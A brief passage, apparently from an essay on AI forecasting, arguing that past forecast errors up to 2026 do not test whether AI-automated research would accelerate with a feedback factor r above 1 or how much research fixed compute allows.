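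The results so far do not test the feedback loop in these forecasts at full strength, because people were still leading most of the research. Someone who underestimated progress up to 2026 could still overestimate how much it will speed up once AI takes over the research. Past forecasting errors do not show whether r is above 1, or how much research a company with fixed compute could do.
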